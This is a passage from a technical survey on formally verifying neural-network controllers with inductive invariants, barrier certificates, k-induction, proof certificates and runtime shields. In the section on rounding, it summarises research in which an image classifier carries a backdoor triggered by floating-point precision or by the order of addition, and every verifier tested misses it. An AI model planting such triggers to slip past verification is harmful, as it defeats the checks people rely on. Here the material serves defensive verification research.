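2. From every state and output that satisfy the bridge, every environment step lands in the candidate.

Together these two requirements imply condition 2. The first involves only the network and the second only the environment, so each can be checked with a tool suited to it.

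The bridge has to relate the network's output to the state. In the counter with a network inside it, suppose the network outputs $-1$ at 0, 1 and 2, and $+1$ at 3. If the bridge only restricts the output to $-1$ or $+1$, it also allows $-1$ at 3, which would move the counter to 4. The proof works if the bridge pairs $-1$ with the states 0 to 2 and $+1$ with 3.

Zhou and Tripakis build these pairs automatically. Their algorithm keeps a list of regions still to check, which at first contains only the whole candidate, and handles each region as follows:

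1. Compute a range that contains every network output for the region, using the bound-propagation tool AutoLIRPA.
2. Use Z3 to check whether every environment step from the region, with any output in that range, lands in the candidate. If so, add the region and its output range to the bridge.
3. If not, check whether all those steps land outside the candidate. If so, stop, because the candidate isn't inductive.
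4. Otherwise, cut the region in half along every coordinate and add the pieces to the list.

When the list is empty, the candidate is inductive. The first requirement holds automatically, because AutoLIRPA's ranges contain every possible output. The regions are independent, so the solver's checks can run in parallel, as Zhou and Tripakis point out.

The algorithm may split forever. The refutation in the third step is especially hard when there are disturbances, because every disturbance must push the state out of the candidate. If a state leaves under a strong disturbance but stays under a weak one, the candidate fails condition 2, but the test cannot show this unless it finds another state from which every step leaves.

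Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on a point moving in a plane. They call the system a 2D maze, although its safe region is a rectangle. The point starts with $x$ between 0.3 and 0.4 and $y$ between 0.6 and 0.7. At each step a network takes $(x, y)$ as input and outputs $(a, b)$, and the point moves by $(0.1a, 0.1b)$ towards a goal. The point must stay where $x$ is between 0.22 and 0.98 and $y$ is between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate invariant, which they supplied by hand, is a slightly smaller rectangle, with $x$ from 0.25 to 0.95 and $y$ from 0.55 to 0.95.

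The nine trained networks each have two hidden ReLU layers. The table gives the times for some of them, with a one-hour limit.

| Units in the two layers | Single query in Z3 | Split method | Result of the split method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.59 s | 0.73 s | proved |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.76 s | 0.42 s | proved |
| 2 × 64 | over 1 hour | 0.76 s | proved |
| 2 × 128 | over 1 hour | 2.21 s | refuted |
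| 2 × 512 | over 1 hour | 3.04 s | proved |
| 2 × 1024 | over 1 hour | 1.94 s | proved |

In a second version, a disturbance multiplies each move by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and Tripakis retrained the nine networks for this version, and the split method proved the candidate for each of them in at most 5.23 seconds. The slowest proof, for a network with 2 × 1024 units, needed 102 splits, 409 runs of AutoLIRPA and 511 calls to Z3. The number of splits affects the time more than the size of the network does, which explains why the largest network in the table took less time than the one with 2 × 512 units.

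We can conclude little about safety from a failed induction, as the refuted case illustrates. Zhou and Tripakis also ran the reachability tool NNV on the version without disturbances, and they report that it failed to prove 50 safe steps for only two networks, 2 × 40 and 2 × 512. It therefore succeeded for the 2 × 128 network, whose candidate isn't inductive. NNV failed on the other two because the error in its computed sets grew, while the inductive proof showed that both are safe for unlimited time.

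Each split produces four pieces with two coordinates but would produce 67 million with 26, so this method suits wide networks with few inputs.

### Barrier functions with curved activations

Vertovec and colleagues apply linear bounds to control barrier functions in continuous time. An ordinary barrier certificate concerns a system whose policy is fixed. A control barrier function instead requires that, at every state in the set, some permitted control keeps the system inside. The proof therefore guarantees safety only if a controller chooses such controls while the system runs.

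In their convention the invariant is the set where $B \ge 0$, with the sign reversed from the earlier sections. The system moves with velocity $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control, and in their experiments the condition is

$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) + \max_u \, \nabla B(x) \cdot g(x)u + B(x) \ge 0$$

The first two terms give the fastest rate at which the controller can make $B$ grow. At the edge of the set, where $B = 0$, that rate must not be negative. The maximum over $u$ is easy to find because the control enters linearly, so each component is best set to one of its two limits.

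The gradient $\nabla B$ is harder to bound than $B$. By the chain rule it is a product of matrices, one for each layer, and a product of two changing quantities isn't linear. Vertovec and colleagues use an inequality due to McCormick. If $p \ge p_0$ and $q \ge q_0$, then $(p-p_0)(q-q_0) \ge 0$, and therefore

$$pq \ge p_0 q + q_0 p - p_0 q_0$$

The right side is linear in $p$ and $q$. Repeating this layer by layer gives linear bounds on the gradient. The method also replaces $f$ and $g$ with linear approximations plus a proven error range. The whole condition then has a linear lower bound on each region. Each region is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so the minimum of this bound is at a corner. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition, the method cuts the region across its longest edge.

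They tested six systems with two to four state variables, using tanh networks and a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The method certified the full state space in all six cases:

| Hidden layers | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635.36 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820.33 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.37 s | 25,446 | timed out |
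| 128, 256, 128 | 144.68 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,146.84 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

The method was over 300 times as fast as dReal on the two networks that both methods could verify. But network size is a poor predictor of running time, since two networks with layers of the same size took 1.66 seconds and 36 minutes.

The formula covers states inside a chosen box. It requires $B < 0$ at the forbidden states in the box, but not along the box's edge. If the set where $B \ge 0$ reaches that edge, the system could leave the box without violating any checked condition. An engineer would have to rule this out separately, for example by counting the edge as forbidden.

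### When the dynamics are learned too

Both sets of experiments used hand-written formulas for the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues note that if $f$ or $g$ is a network, bound propagation can also produce the linear bounds for it. For a world model that moves in discrete steps, the check needs no gradient because it concerns $B(f(z,d))$, which is one network applied to the output of another.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks a learned dynamics network and a certificate network together. The certificates prove that a disturbance doesn't grow as it spreads from one vehicle, drone or power source to the next. This is a stability property rather than avoidance of a forbidden set, but the query has the same form, comparing a function of the next state with a function of the current state.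 Because each agent's next state depends only on its own state, its neighbours' states and a disturbance, the method can replace one query about the whole group with a smaller query for each agent, which existing network verifiers can handle.

They also require the inequality to hold with a margin of at least $L_V\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest possible error in the predicted next state and $L_V$ bounds how fast the certificate can change with the state. They measure the prediction error on a grid and add an allowance for the gaps between grid points. That allowance depends on how fast the true dynamics can change, which they assume is known from physics.

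### Rounding in the deployed network

All these proofs concern networks that compute with real numbers. A deployed network usually computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of operations can also change the result, because $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 in both formats.

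*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs that exploit floating-point errors to expose false proofs by two verifiers. A verifier can round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up so that they always contain the exact real-number result. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds may still not contain the deployed network's output, because the network may add the same numbers in a different order.

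Szász and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an image classifier for handwritten digits. They added small groups of weights whose sum depends on the numerical precision or the order of addition, and used that sum to trigger a hidden change in the network's behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor ran them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the same processor ran them one at a time. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the three triggered by order, although none of the eight environments tested set off that last one.

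An attacker in effect designed these networks, and accidental differences are usually far smaller. When Zhou and Tripakis converted their controllers from one file format to another, the outputs differed by at most about $10^{-6}$ over a million random inputs per network. Still, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs.

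Errors in a deployed network's output are most dangerous to an inductive invariant when some successor lands exactly on its edge. In the worked example, the state 1 is on the edge and leads to itself. If the network's result were $10^{-6}$ too high at each step, the state would leave the candidate at once and could reach 2 after a million steps. In the rotating system, successors stay about 0.14 inside the disc's edge, so an error of $10^{-6}$ doesn't matter.

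The step relation can therefore include rounding error as one more disturbance, provided someone proves a limit on it. For ordinary sums, numerical analysis shows that adding $n$ products in any order in 32-bit arithmetic gives an error of at most about $n \times 6 \times 10^{-8}$ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,024 products whose absolute values add up to 10, that is about 0.0006. This limit is much larger than the errors people normally observe, and it has to be carried through every layer, but a candidate invariant with a reasonable margin can tolerate it. Calculating the limit would also expose the weights of $2^{24}$ in the planted backdoors, because they make it enormous. Fast convolution methods need their own analysis, since they do more than reorder a sum.

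Another option is to specify exactly how the network does its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks, doesn't record enough detail for this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* explains that a few researchers instead write the network as a C program and verify the program. Integer networks, like those that Giacobbe and colleagues trained for circuits, avoid rounding if the hardware has enough bits for every sum.

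### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is a large program, and a single mistake in it can make it report a false invariant as proved. An engineer can check a reported counterexample by running one step from that state, but has no comparable test to run when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists.

At the 2023 verification competition, the team behind the Marabou verifier reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers. No participant had found a counterexample to any of them, so comparing results didn't expose an error. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason to test verifiers on problems with known answers.

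One benchmark tests verifiers on 26 networks that together contain 206 hidden counterexamples. Each network is trained to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the standard attacks that search for misclassified inputs. A verifier that tries such an attack first finds nothing and has to attempt a proof. Any proof it then reports for one of these problems must be wrong, because each has a counterexample. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN is built on AutoLIRPA, the tool that Zhou and Tripakis used. The problems concern image classification and similar tasks, so a verifier that passes them could still have bugs that affect the longer formulas of an inductive check.

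### Proofs that a second program can check

Proving the verifier correct would be better than testing it, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes such a proof as nearly infeasible for a mature tool. Instead, the verifier can output a proof of its result that a much simpler program can check. Engineers then need to trust only the checker.

The worked example has a very short proof of this kind. Write $a$ for $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and $b$ for $\text{ReLU}(-z)$. A violation at the upper edge would have to satisfy

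$$a \le \frac{z+1}{2}, \qquad b \le \frac{1-z}{2}, \qquad a + b > 1$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a + b \le 1$, which contradicts the third. The proof consists of the numbers 1, 1 and 1, by which the three inequalities are multiplied before being added. Such a list is a Farkas certificate, and one exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker must also confirm the two ReLU bounds, which follow from $-1 \le z \le 1$. If the verifier split the candidate, the checker needs a certificate for each piece and must confirm that the pieces cover the whole candidate.

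Checking the multipliers takes little work, even though finding them can take a long search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The checker uses exact fractions, so the result doesn't depend on the tolerances of the solver that found the proof. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that a certificate for a problem with $d$ variables never needs more than $d+1$ of the problem's inequalities.

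That limit applies to one linear region, and a proof may involve very many regions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that existing tools tend to store every intermediate result, which makes the proofs extremely large and slows the checkers. The paper's method removes the results that the final proof doesn't use.

The checker has to be trustworthy too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker built into Marabou is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same rounding errors as the verifier. Researchers have since written a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language in which they could also prove properties of the checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls the result the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification.

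*TorchLean* (2026) lets an engineer define the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and use that definition both to run the network and to state theorems about it, including invariance conditions and barrier inequalities. This removes the risk that a file conversion changes the network between proof and deployment. Lean can also check bounds computed by a faster external program. But if the theorem describes a network over the real numbers, even a fully checked proof does not cover rounding errors in deployment, so the query must include an allowance for them before the verifier starts.

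## Repairing the candidate, the network or the claim after a failed check

When a candidate fails condition 2, the engineer cannot tell what to repair from a counterexample to induction or the answer "unknown". The candidate may include states that the system never visits, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove a condition that holds. The system may also be unsafe, in which case no candidate can pass every condition.

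### Finding out why the check failed

Running a neural network takes far less time than verifying it, so engineers can use simulation to tell these cases apart:

1. Run one step of the real network from the reported state. If the successor lies inside the candidate, the bounds were too loose. If the verifier reported no state, sample some from the regions it left undecided.
2. If the successor really lies outside, keep running. If the run enters the forbidden set, no inductive invariant can contain the reported state.
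3. In that case, look for a run from a starting state to the reported state. If one exists, the system is unsafe. If none turns up, remove the reported state from the candidate.
4. If the run stays away from the forbidden set, the candidate may be too small. Add the states that the run visits.

For the network that computed an absolute value, the diagnosis ends at the first test. The check failed only because of the interval bounds, so splitting the region was the right repair. In the modulo-8 counter, the candidate "not 5" fails at 3, which leads directly to 5. No run from 0 reaches 3, so 3 must be removed from the candidate. The candidate {0, 2} fails at 2, but the run from 2 passes through 4 and 6 before returning to 0, so 4 and 6 must be added.

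The last two tests can mislead. A search that finds no run to a state doesn't prove that the state is unreachable, and a simulation may miss a disturbance that causes a failure. A wrong diagnosis wastes time, but it can't produce a false proof.

It also helps to simulate from the starting states before attempting a proof. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, simulated 4,000 runs for each of several networks on a task in which one spacecraft docks with another and must fly more slowly the closer it gets. A network with two layers of 32 units docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs. No invariant can prove that network safe, so the only useful repair is to retrain it. A network with two layers of 64 units passed every run, which makes a proof worth trying but does not replace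 one.

### Strengthening and weakening the candidate

Strengthening a candidate adds conditions and so removes states, while weakening it adds states. The candidate must include every starting state and exclude every forbidden state, so if a repair would break either rule, the fault is in the network or the claim.

With real-valued states, a good repair removes a whole region for a reason that applies throughout it. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, give a useful example. An object has position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, and a controller applies a force $u$, so that

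$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u$$

Suppose the candidate is the square where position and velocity both lie between $-1$ and 1. At the corner $(1, 1)$ the object is at the edge and moving outward. The force can only change the velocity, so the object leaves the square whatever the controller does, and retraining the controller would not help.

The square becomes a workable candidate if we add the condition $-1 \le x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, which cuts off that corner and the opposite one. With the controller $u = -2x_1 - 3x_2$, we can check the new edges by hand:

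- Where $x_1 = 1$, the new condition forces $x_2 \le 0$, so the position does not increase.
- Where $x_2 = 1$, it forces $x_1$ to lie between $-1$ and 0, so the velocity changes at a rate of at most $-1$.
- Where $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, the sum changes at a rate of $-2x_1 - 2x_2 = -2$.

The same argument applies to the opposite edges by symmetry, so no run leaves the new set. The repair is valid only if no starting state lies in the corners it removed.

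Sometimes the family of candidates is too limited. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) searched for polynomial barrier functions for a pendulum. They found no suitable invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but with degree 4, verification took 22.6 seconds. A more flexible family can also make the search too slow. For a line of eight cars, degree 2 took 173 seconds, degree 4 took 540 seconds, and degree 8 timed out. When the candidate is a single linear bound, a binary search over its limit is enough. Language models can also suggest new conditions, but they have been much worse at repairing failed invariants than at proposing new ones.

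### Looking back more than one step

The candidate "not 5" fails because the check looks at a single step and therefore has to consider a counter that sits at 3 for no reason. k-induction keeps the candidate and asks for more history. A property $P$ is k-inductive if:

1. In every run from a starting state, the first $k$ states $s_0, \dots, s_{k-1}$ satisfy $P$.
2. Whenever $k$ consecutive states satisfy $P$, so does every state that can follow the last of them:

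$$s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_k \;\text{ and }\; P(s_0), \dots, P(s_{k-1}) \;\Rightarrow\; P(s_k)$$

The first condition guarantees $P$ in the first $k$ states, and the second extends it one state at a time, so $P$ holds in every state of the run. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary induction.

For the counter and the property "not 5", the second condition gives these results:

| $k$ | Sequence that ends at 5 | Result |
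|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 5 | fails |
| 2 | 1 → 3 → 5 | fails |
| 3 | 7 → 1 → 3 → 5 | fails |
| 4 | 5 → 7 → 1 → 3 → 5 | succeeds, because the sequence begins with 5 |

The first condition also holds at $k = 4$, since the first four states are 0, 2, 4 and 6. The proof therefore succeeds without using the fact that the counter is always even.

The states that avoid 5 now and for the next three steps are exactly the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6. In general, if $P$ is k-inductive, the states from which every run satisfies $P$ now and for the next $k-1$ steps form an ordinary inductive invariant. So k-induction can't prove a system safe if it has no inductive invariant. It lets us write the invariant more briefly, but the solver has to reason about $k$ copies of the step. If the step contains a network with 64 ReLUs, then $k = 4$ means 256 of them.

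Raising $k$ does not always help. Suppose a number $x$ starts between $-1$ and 0, doubles at each step, and must stay below 1. For any $k$, a run from $2^{-k}$ stays below 1 for $k$ states and then reaches 1, so the induction check for $x < 1$ fails. The condition $x \le 0$ passes with ordinary induction. In a finite system, we can avoid such endless failures by requiring the $k$ states to be distinct, since a long enough run has to repeat a state. This does not help with real numbers, because a run may never repeat a state.

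### Barrier functions that may rise for a while

Wooding and colleagues apply k-induction to neural barrier functions. Write $f^k(x)$ for the state $k$ steps after $x$. For some $\epsilon > 0$, their conditions are:

- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state
- $B(x) > (k-1)\epsilon$ at every forbidden state
- $B(f(x)) \le B(x) + \epsilon$ wherever $B(x) \le (k-1)\epsilon$
- $B(f^k(x)) \le B(x)$ wherever $B(x) \le 0$

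From a state with $B \le 0$, $B$ may rise by up to $\epsilon$ at each of the next $k-1$ steps, but at step $k$ it must be at or below its starting value. $B$ therefore never exceeds $(k-1)\epsilon$, and every forbidden state has a value of $B$ greater than that.

This lets the box work for the system that rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by 10% at each step, where no box was inductive. Let $B$ be the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$, minus 1, and take $k = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$. One step can multiply the larger coordinate by up to 1.273, so $B$ rises by at most $0.273 \times 1.4 \approx 0.38$ from any state with $B \le 0.4$. Two steps make a quarter turn, which only swaps the coordinates and changes a sign, and shrink both to 81% of their size, so $B$ does not increase over two steps. The forbidden states have $y \ge 1.5$ and therefore $B \ge 0.5$. All four conditions hold, so the proof does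 not need a disc.

Wooding and colleagues also don't assume that the dynamics are known. They write the next state as $A\,D(x)$, where $D$ is a list of functions chosen in advance and $A$ is an unknown matrix. In their hardest example, $D$ contains six functions, including $e^{-x_1}$ and $\sin^2 x_1$, and they record a single run of seven states. If the six transitions are independent, only one matrix fits them, and solving a set of linear equations recovers it exactly, which gives the solver an ordinary formula to work with.

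This requires noise-free data and a list that contains every function in the true dynamics. If the system is $x' = ax$ and the state moves from 2 to 1.8, then $a$ is 0.9. A reading of 1.82 would give 0.91, and the proof would be about a different system. No finite recording can confirm that the list is complete, because a missing function might be zero at all the recorded states. A proof about a world model's rollouts doesn't need this method, since the weights already supply the dynamics. The method is more relevant to the physical machine, where measurements contain noise. Wooding and colleagues say that existing work on noisy data could extend the method.

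The tests covered three systems with two state variables each. The hardest one used $k = 2$, 1,000 samples and a network with four hidden units. The solver dReal rejected the first candidate. Retraining with 20 added points from within 0.1 of the counterexample produced a second candidate, which passed. For a polynomial system with $k = 3$, a candidate passed at the seventh iteration.

In all three cases, the same function failed the ordinary conditions. Wooding and colleagues conclude that only the k-inductive conditions could give a valid solution for the hardest system, but their test covers only that one function, and training directly for $k = 1$ might have found another that works. They report, without giving counts, that the k-inductive version generally needed fewer iterations. Their proof also assumes that no step leaves the square where both coordinates lie between $-2$ and 2. In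 the hardest example, the run from the starting state $(1.5, -1)$ leaves that square within 12 steps, and the checked conditions don't cover the run after that.

### Training on counterexamples, and on whole sets

When the CEGIS loop retrains a neural barrier function on a single counterexample, the violation often moves to a nearby point, so Wooding and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues both add a cluster of points around the counterexample. Wang (2023), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also trains on points from cells where the verifier could not prove the barrier conditions. This can help even if the network already satisfies the conditions there, because a larger margin makes the bounds tight enough to prove it.

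Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step. Their set-based training computes the loss from guaranteed bounds on the network's output over whole sets instead of from sampled points. Their systems move in continuous time with velocity $f(x)$, and each training round has four parts:

1. Compute a lower bound on $B$ over the forbidden set, and penalise the network if the bound is not positive.
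2. Compute an upper bound on $B$ over the starting set, and penalise the network if the bound is positive.
3. Cover the surface where $B = 0$ with zonotopes, by splitting the state space repeatedly and discarding regions in which $B$ cannot be zero.
4. For each zonotope, compute an upper bound on $\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x)$, the rate at which $B$ changes along a run, and penalise the network if the bound is not negative.

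If the total loss reaches zero, the bounds themselves prove that $B$ is a barrier certificate. Training also favours networks that are easy to bound, so it reduces both loose bounds and real violations.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine dimensions, using ten random initialisations for each. Every run produced a certificate, and the average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight dimensions, set-based training took 1.0 second, while the counterexample-guided tool FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although they describe it as consistently slower. On one of those four, it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

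The perfect success rate also depends on the choice of network for each system. In the paper's comparison of three networks and four ways of splitting the space, success on one three-dimensional system ranged from 0% to 100%. On the system with exponential dynamics, a single linear layer never worked, and a deeper network succeeded in 0% to 90% of runs, depending on the splitting. Each training round takes longer with more zonotopes, and covering a surface in a high-dimensional space may require very many. The method also needs bounds on $f$. The 13 systems have short formulas, but a learned model would need bound propagation as well.

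### Changing the controller so that an invariant exists

If the system is unsafe, or only a very complicated invariant exists, the engineer can fix the set first and train the controller to keep the state inside it. Harapanahalli and Coogan do this for polytopes, sets with flat faces like the square with two corners cut off. For that square, their method treats $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ as three coordinates, which turns the polytope into a box in three dimensions. It then tightens its bounds using the fact that the third coordinate is the sum of the other two. For each face, the method computes a guaranteed bound on how fast the state can move outward. If the bounds rule out outward movement at every face, the polytope is invariant. The training loss penalises the faces where they don't.

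A single evaluation of these bounds checks every face, so training can include the check at each step. Harapanahalli and Coogan first trained a controller for a two-wheeled segway with three state variables and an uncertainty of 2% in each of 11 physical parameters. Training took 11.4 seconds after 139 seconds of preparation, compared with 2,758 seconds for an earlier method that samples the boundary of its set, but the earlier method certified a set with about 100 times the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan attribute the smaller set to fixing the polytope's shape before training, whereas the earlier method can adjust its set.

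They also trained one controller shared by a line of vehicles, each subject to a 10% disturbance in its acceleration. With 28 vehicles, the system has 56 state variables, and training took 1,040 seconds. This is large for an invariance proof with a neural controller in the loop, but the problem is easier because every vehicle has the same simple dynamics and the polytope limits each one separately. The loss rewarded only invariance, so the experiment did not test how well such a controller would do another job at the same time.

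Retraining a policy is a legitimate repair because the engineer then deploys the new policy. A world model, however, is supposed to describe a real system, which retraining doesn't change. Suppose each step of the real system rotates the state and increases its magnitude by 1%. If we train the model until some disc is invariant, it may learn to shrink the state by 1% instead. The proof would then be correct for the model's rollouts, but the real state would spiral outward. After retraining the model this way, the engineer has to measure its prediction error again.

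### Putting a simpler program in charge at the edge

Zhu and colleagues left the network alone and proved something about a much simpler controller. Their method has an offline part:

1. Choose a starting state that no invariant covers yet, and a region of starting states around it.
2. Search for a linear formula that imitates the network's actions on simulated runs, with a large penalty for entering the forbidden set. For a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, one result was $-12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$.
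3. Use a convex solver to look for a polynomial barrier function that proves this formula safe from that region.
4. If the solver finds none, halve the radius of the region and try again. If it succeeds, save the formula with its invariant, and continue until the invariants cover every starting state.

While the system runs, a shield predicts the state that the network's proposed action would lead to. If that state lies inside the invariant, the system takes the network's action. Otherwise it takes the action given by the linear formula, which is proved to keep the state inside. Safety follows by the usual induction, which doesn't use the network's weights. If disturbances act on the system, the prediction has to cover all of them.

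Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 variables, running each one 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. For a pendulum with strict limits, the network alone failed 60 times. With the shield, it never failed, and the shield replaced only 65 of the 5 million actions. For the 18-variable oscillator, the network alone failed 371 times, and the shield intervened 93,703 times and added 21% to the running time. The shield added less than 10% for the other systems. The shielded network also performed better than the linear formulas alone. On the cart and pole, it settled in 681 steps on average, compared with 1,913 for the formulas.

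The shield is also quicker to replace than the network. After Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 15 centimetres longer, they needed 483 seconds to build a new shield, while a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds to train. Both the proof and the runtime prediction rely on a formula for the dynamics and an exact reading of the state. The formula treats motion as straight steps of 0.01 seconds, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear systems.

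### Dividing a hard claim into stages

In the docking task, Mandal and colleagues used one certificate to prove too much, both that the spacecraft always docks and that it never enters a forbidden state on the way. The certificate is a network $V$ that must be at most 1 at the starting states and above 1 at the forbidden ones, and its value must fall by at least $10^{-7}$ at every step until docking. They trained the controller and $V$ together until the loss was zero, searched for violations with the verifier Marabou, added training points near each counterexample, and repeated. The controller had two layers of 20 units and the certificate two layers of 30.

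With a limit of 12 hours and five attempts per problem, this loop succeeded once, for starting positions within 1 metre of the target in each direction. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of $V$ by hand at the docked and forbidden states, so the network no longer had to learn those values. This extended the result to 3 metres, but every attempt at 4 metres ran out of time.

Proving the claim in stages extended it to a larger starting region. The first controller brings the spacecraft in from a small region. Each later controller starts from a larger region and only has to reach states that the previous certificate covers. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction and took a little over 9 hours in total. Because the active controller depends on the stage, the state should include the stage number.

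Rounding in the deployed network could cancel the fall in $V$ that the proof requires, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. If $V$ fell by only $10^{-7}$ per step, it would take ten million steps to drop by 1, although simulated dockings usually took about 50. The certificate does not cover what happens after docking.

In the companion paper *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) changed the controller's design to make a k-induction proof easier. They cut its two hidden layers from 256 units to 20, replaced tanh with ReLU, and removed the spacecraft's speed and the speed limit from its inputs. They also changed the reward to measure distance as $|x| + |y|$, which matches the property they wanted to prove by induction. They report that k-induction then proved that the spacecraft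 docks, but they relied on certificates for the speed limit. Several methods based on computing reachable sets failed on the same task.

### Narrowing the claim

An engineer can also make a failed check pass by weakening the claim. For the robot with the distance sensor, the check passes without any change to the robot if the assumed maximum sensor error is reduced from 1.1 metres to 1 metre. This repair is sound if tests or the manufacturer's data support the smaller range. Otherwise, the robot could still enter a forbidden configuration when the error exceeds 1 metre, which the theorem no longer covers.

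The same applies to a smaller starting set, a shorter horizon or a smaller forbidden set. Zhu and colleagues shrink the starting region after a failure, but they must then cover the remaining starting states with other programs, so the final claim is unchanged. The companion docking study reduced the greatest starting distance from 150 metres to 5, and its k-induction result is for that easier problem. Anyone who narrows a claim should state the new range with the theorem and, where possible, have the running system detect inputs outside it.

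### Why the loop may never end

The number that doubles at each step also shows that removing states can go on forever. The candidate "below 1" fails at every number from 0.5 up to 1, because doubling takes those numbers to 1 or more. After we remove them, the check fails between 0.25 and 0.5, then between 0.125 and 0.25, and so on. Each repair is correct, but the loop never reaches $x \le 0$. Adding states can go on forever too. If a number starts at 0 and moves halfway to 1 at each step, we can add 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on without finishing, although "between 0 and 1" passes the check immediately.

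In practice, repair may also fail because the chosen family contains no invariant, as with degree-2 polynomials for the pendulum. Retraining a network on a new counterexample may break a condition that held before. Zhu and colleagues point out that their loop may not terminate, because the starting regions can become arbitrarily small.

Under stronger assumptions, the loop must stop. Let $g(x) = B(f(x)) - \lambda B(x)$, so that the step condition is $g(x) \le 0$. Suppose that each time the learner trains, it achieves $g(x) \le -m$ at every point in its data, and that $g$ never changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance. At a counterexample $g$ is positive, so the counterexample must be more than $m/K$ away from every earlier point. Only finitely many such points fit into a bounded region, so the loop eventually runs out of counterexamples. If $m/K$ is 0.01 and the state is a single number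 between $-1$ and 1, the loop can find at most 200 counterexamples. In ten dimensions the same spacing leaves room for about $10^{23}$, so the guarantee is of little practical use there.

The margin still gives a useful stopping rule. If the learner can prove that no function in its family fits the data with margin $m$, more counterexamples won't help, and the engineer should choose a richer family or a smaller margin. A mixed-integer solver can prove this for a small network, but gradient training can't, because it may get stuck at a loss above zero even when a suitable function exists. Mandal and colleagues therefore ran five independent attempts at each problem, and the times varied widely.

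The counterexamples themselves often show that a loop has stalled:

- If they crowd closer and closer together, the boundary may have the wrong shape, or successors may land exactly on it.
- If runs from them take longer each time to reach the forbidden set, the loop is probably removing thin layers, as in the doubling example.
- If old ones return after retraining, the network may be too small to satisfy all the conditions at once.
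- If the verifier reports only ever smaller undecided cells, more margin will help more than more splitting.

An engineer should set limits on time, $k$ and the smallest cell size before starting the loop. If the loop reaches a limit, the result is "not proved", however many counterexamples it has removed.

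## A complete proof for the memory of a recurrent network

A recurrent network stores some of its internal values and uses them at the next step, so an input can affect the output many steps later. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) proves properties of such networks by finding inductive invariants for the stored values. Its first example has a memory of one number, so we can go through the whole loop by hand, from the claim to the proof.

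### The claim, and the method before 2020

The memory $m$ starts at 0. At each step the network reads an input $x$ and computes $\text{ReLU}(m + x)$, which is both the output and the new memory. For example, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. We assume that every $x$ lies between −3 and 3, and we want to prove that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

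Jacoby and colleagues knew of only one earlier general method, called unrolling. It makes a copy of the network for each step and feeds each copy's stored values into the next. Unrolling five steps produces an ordinary network with five inputs and no memory, which existing verifiers can handle. But the unrolled network grows with every step, and real speech networks may run for hundreds of steps.

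### Replacing the memory with a bounded input

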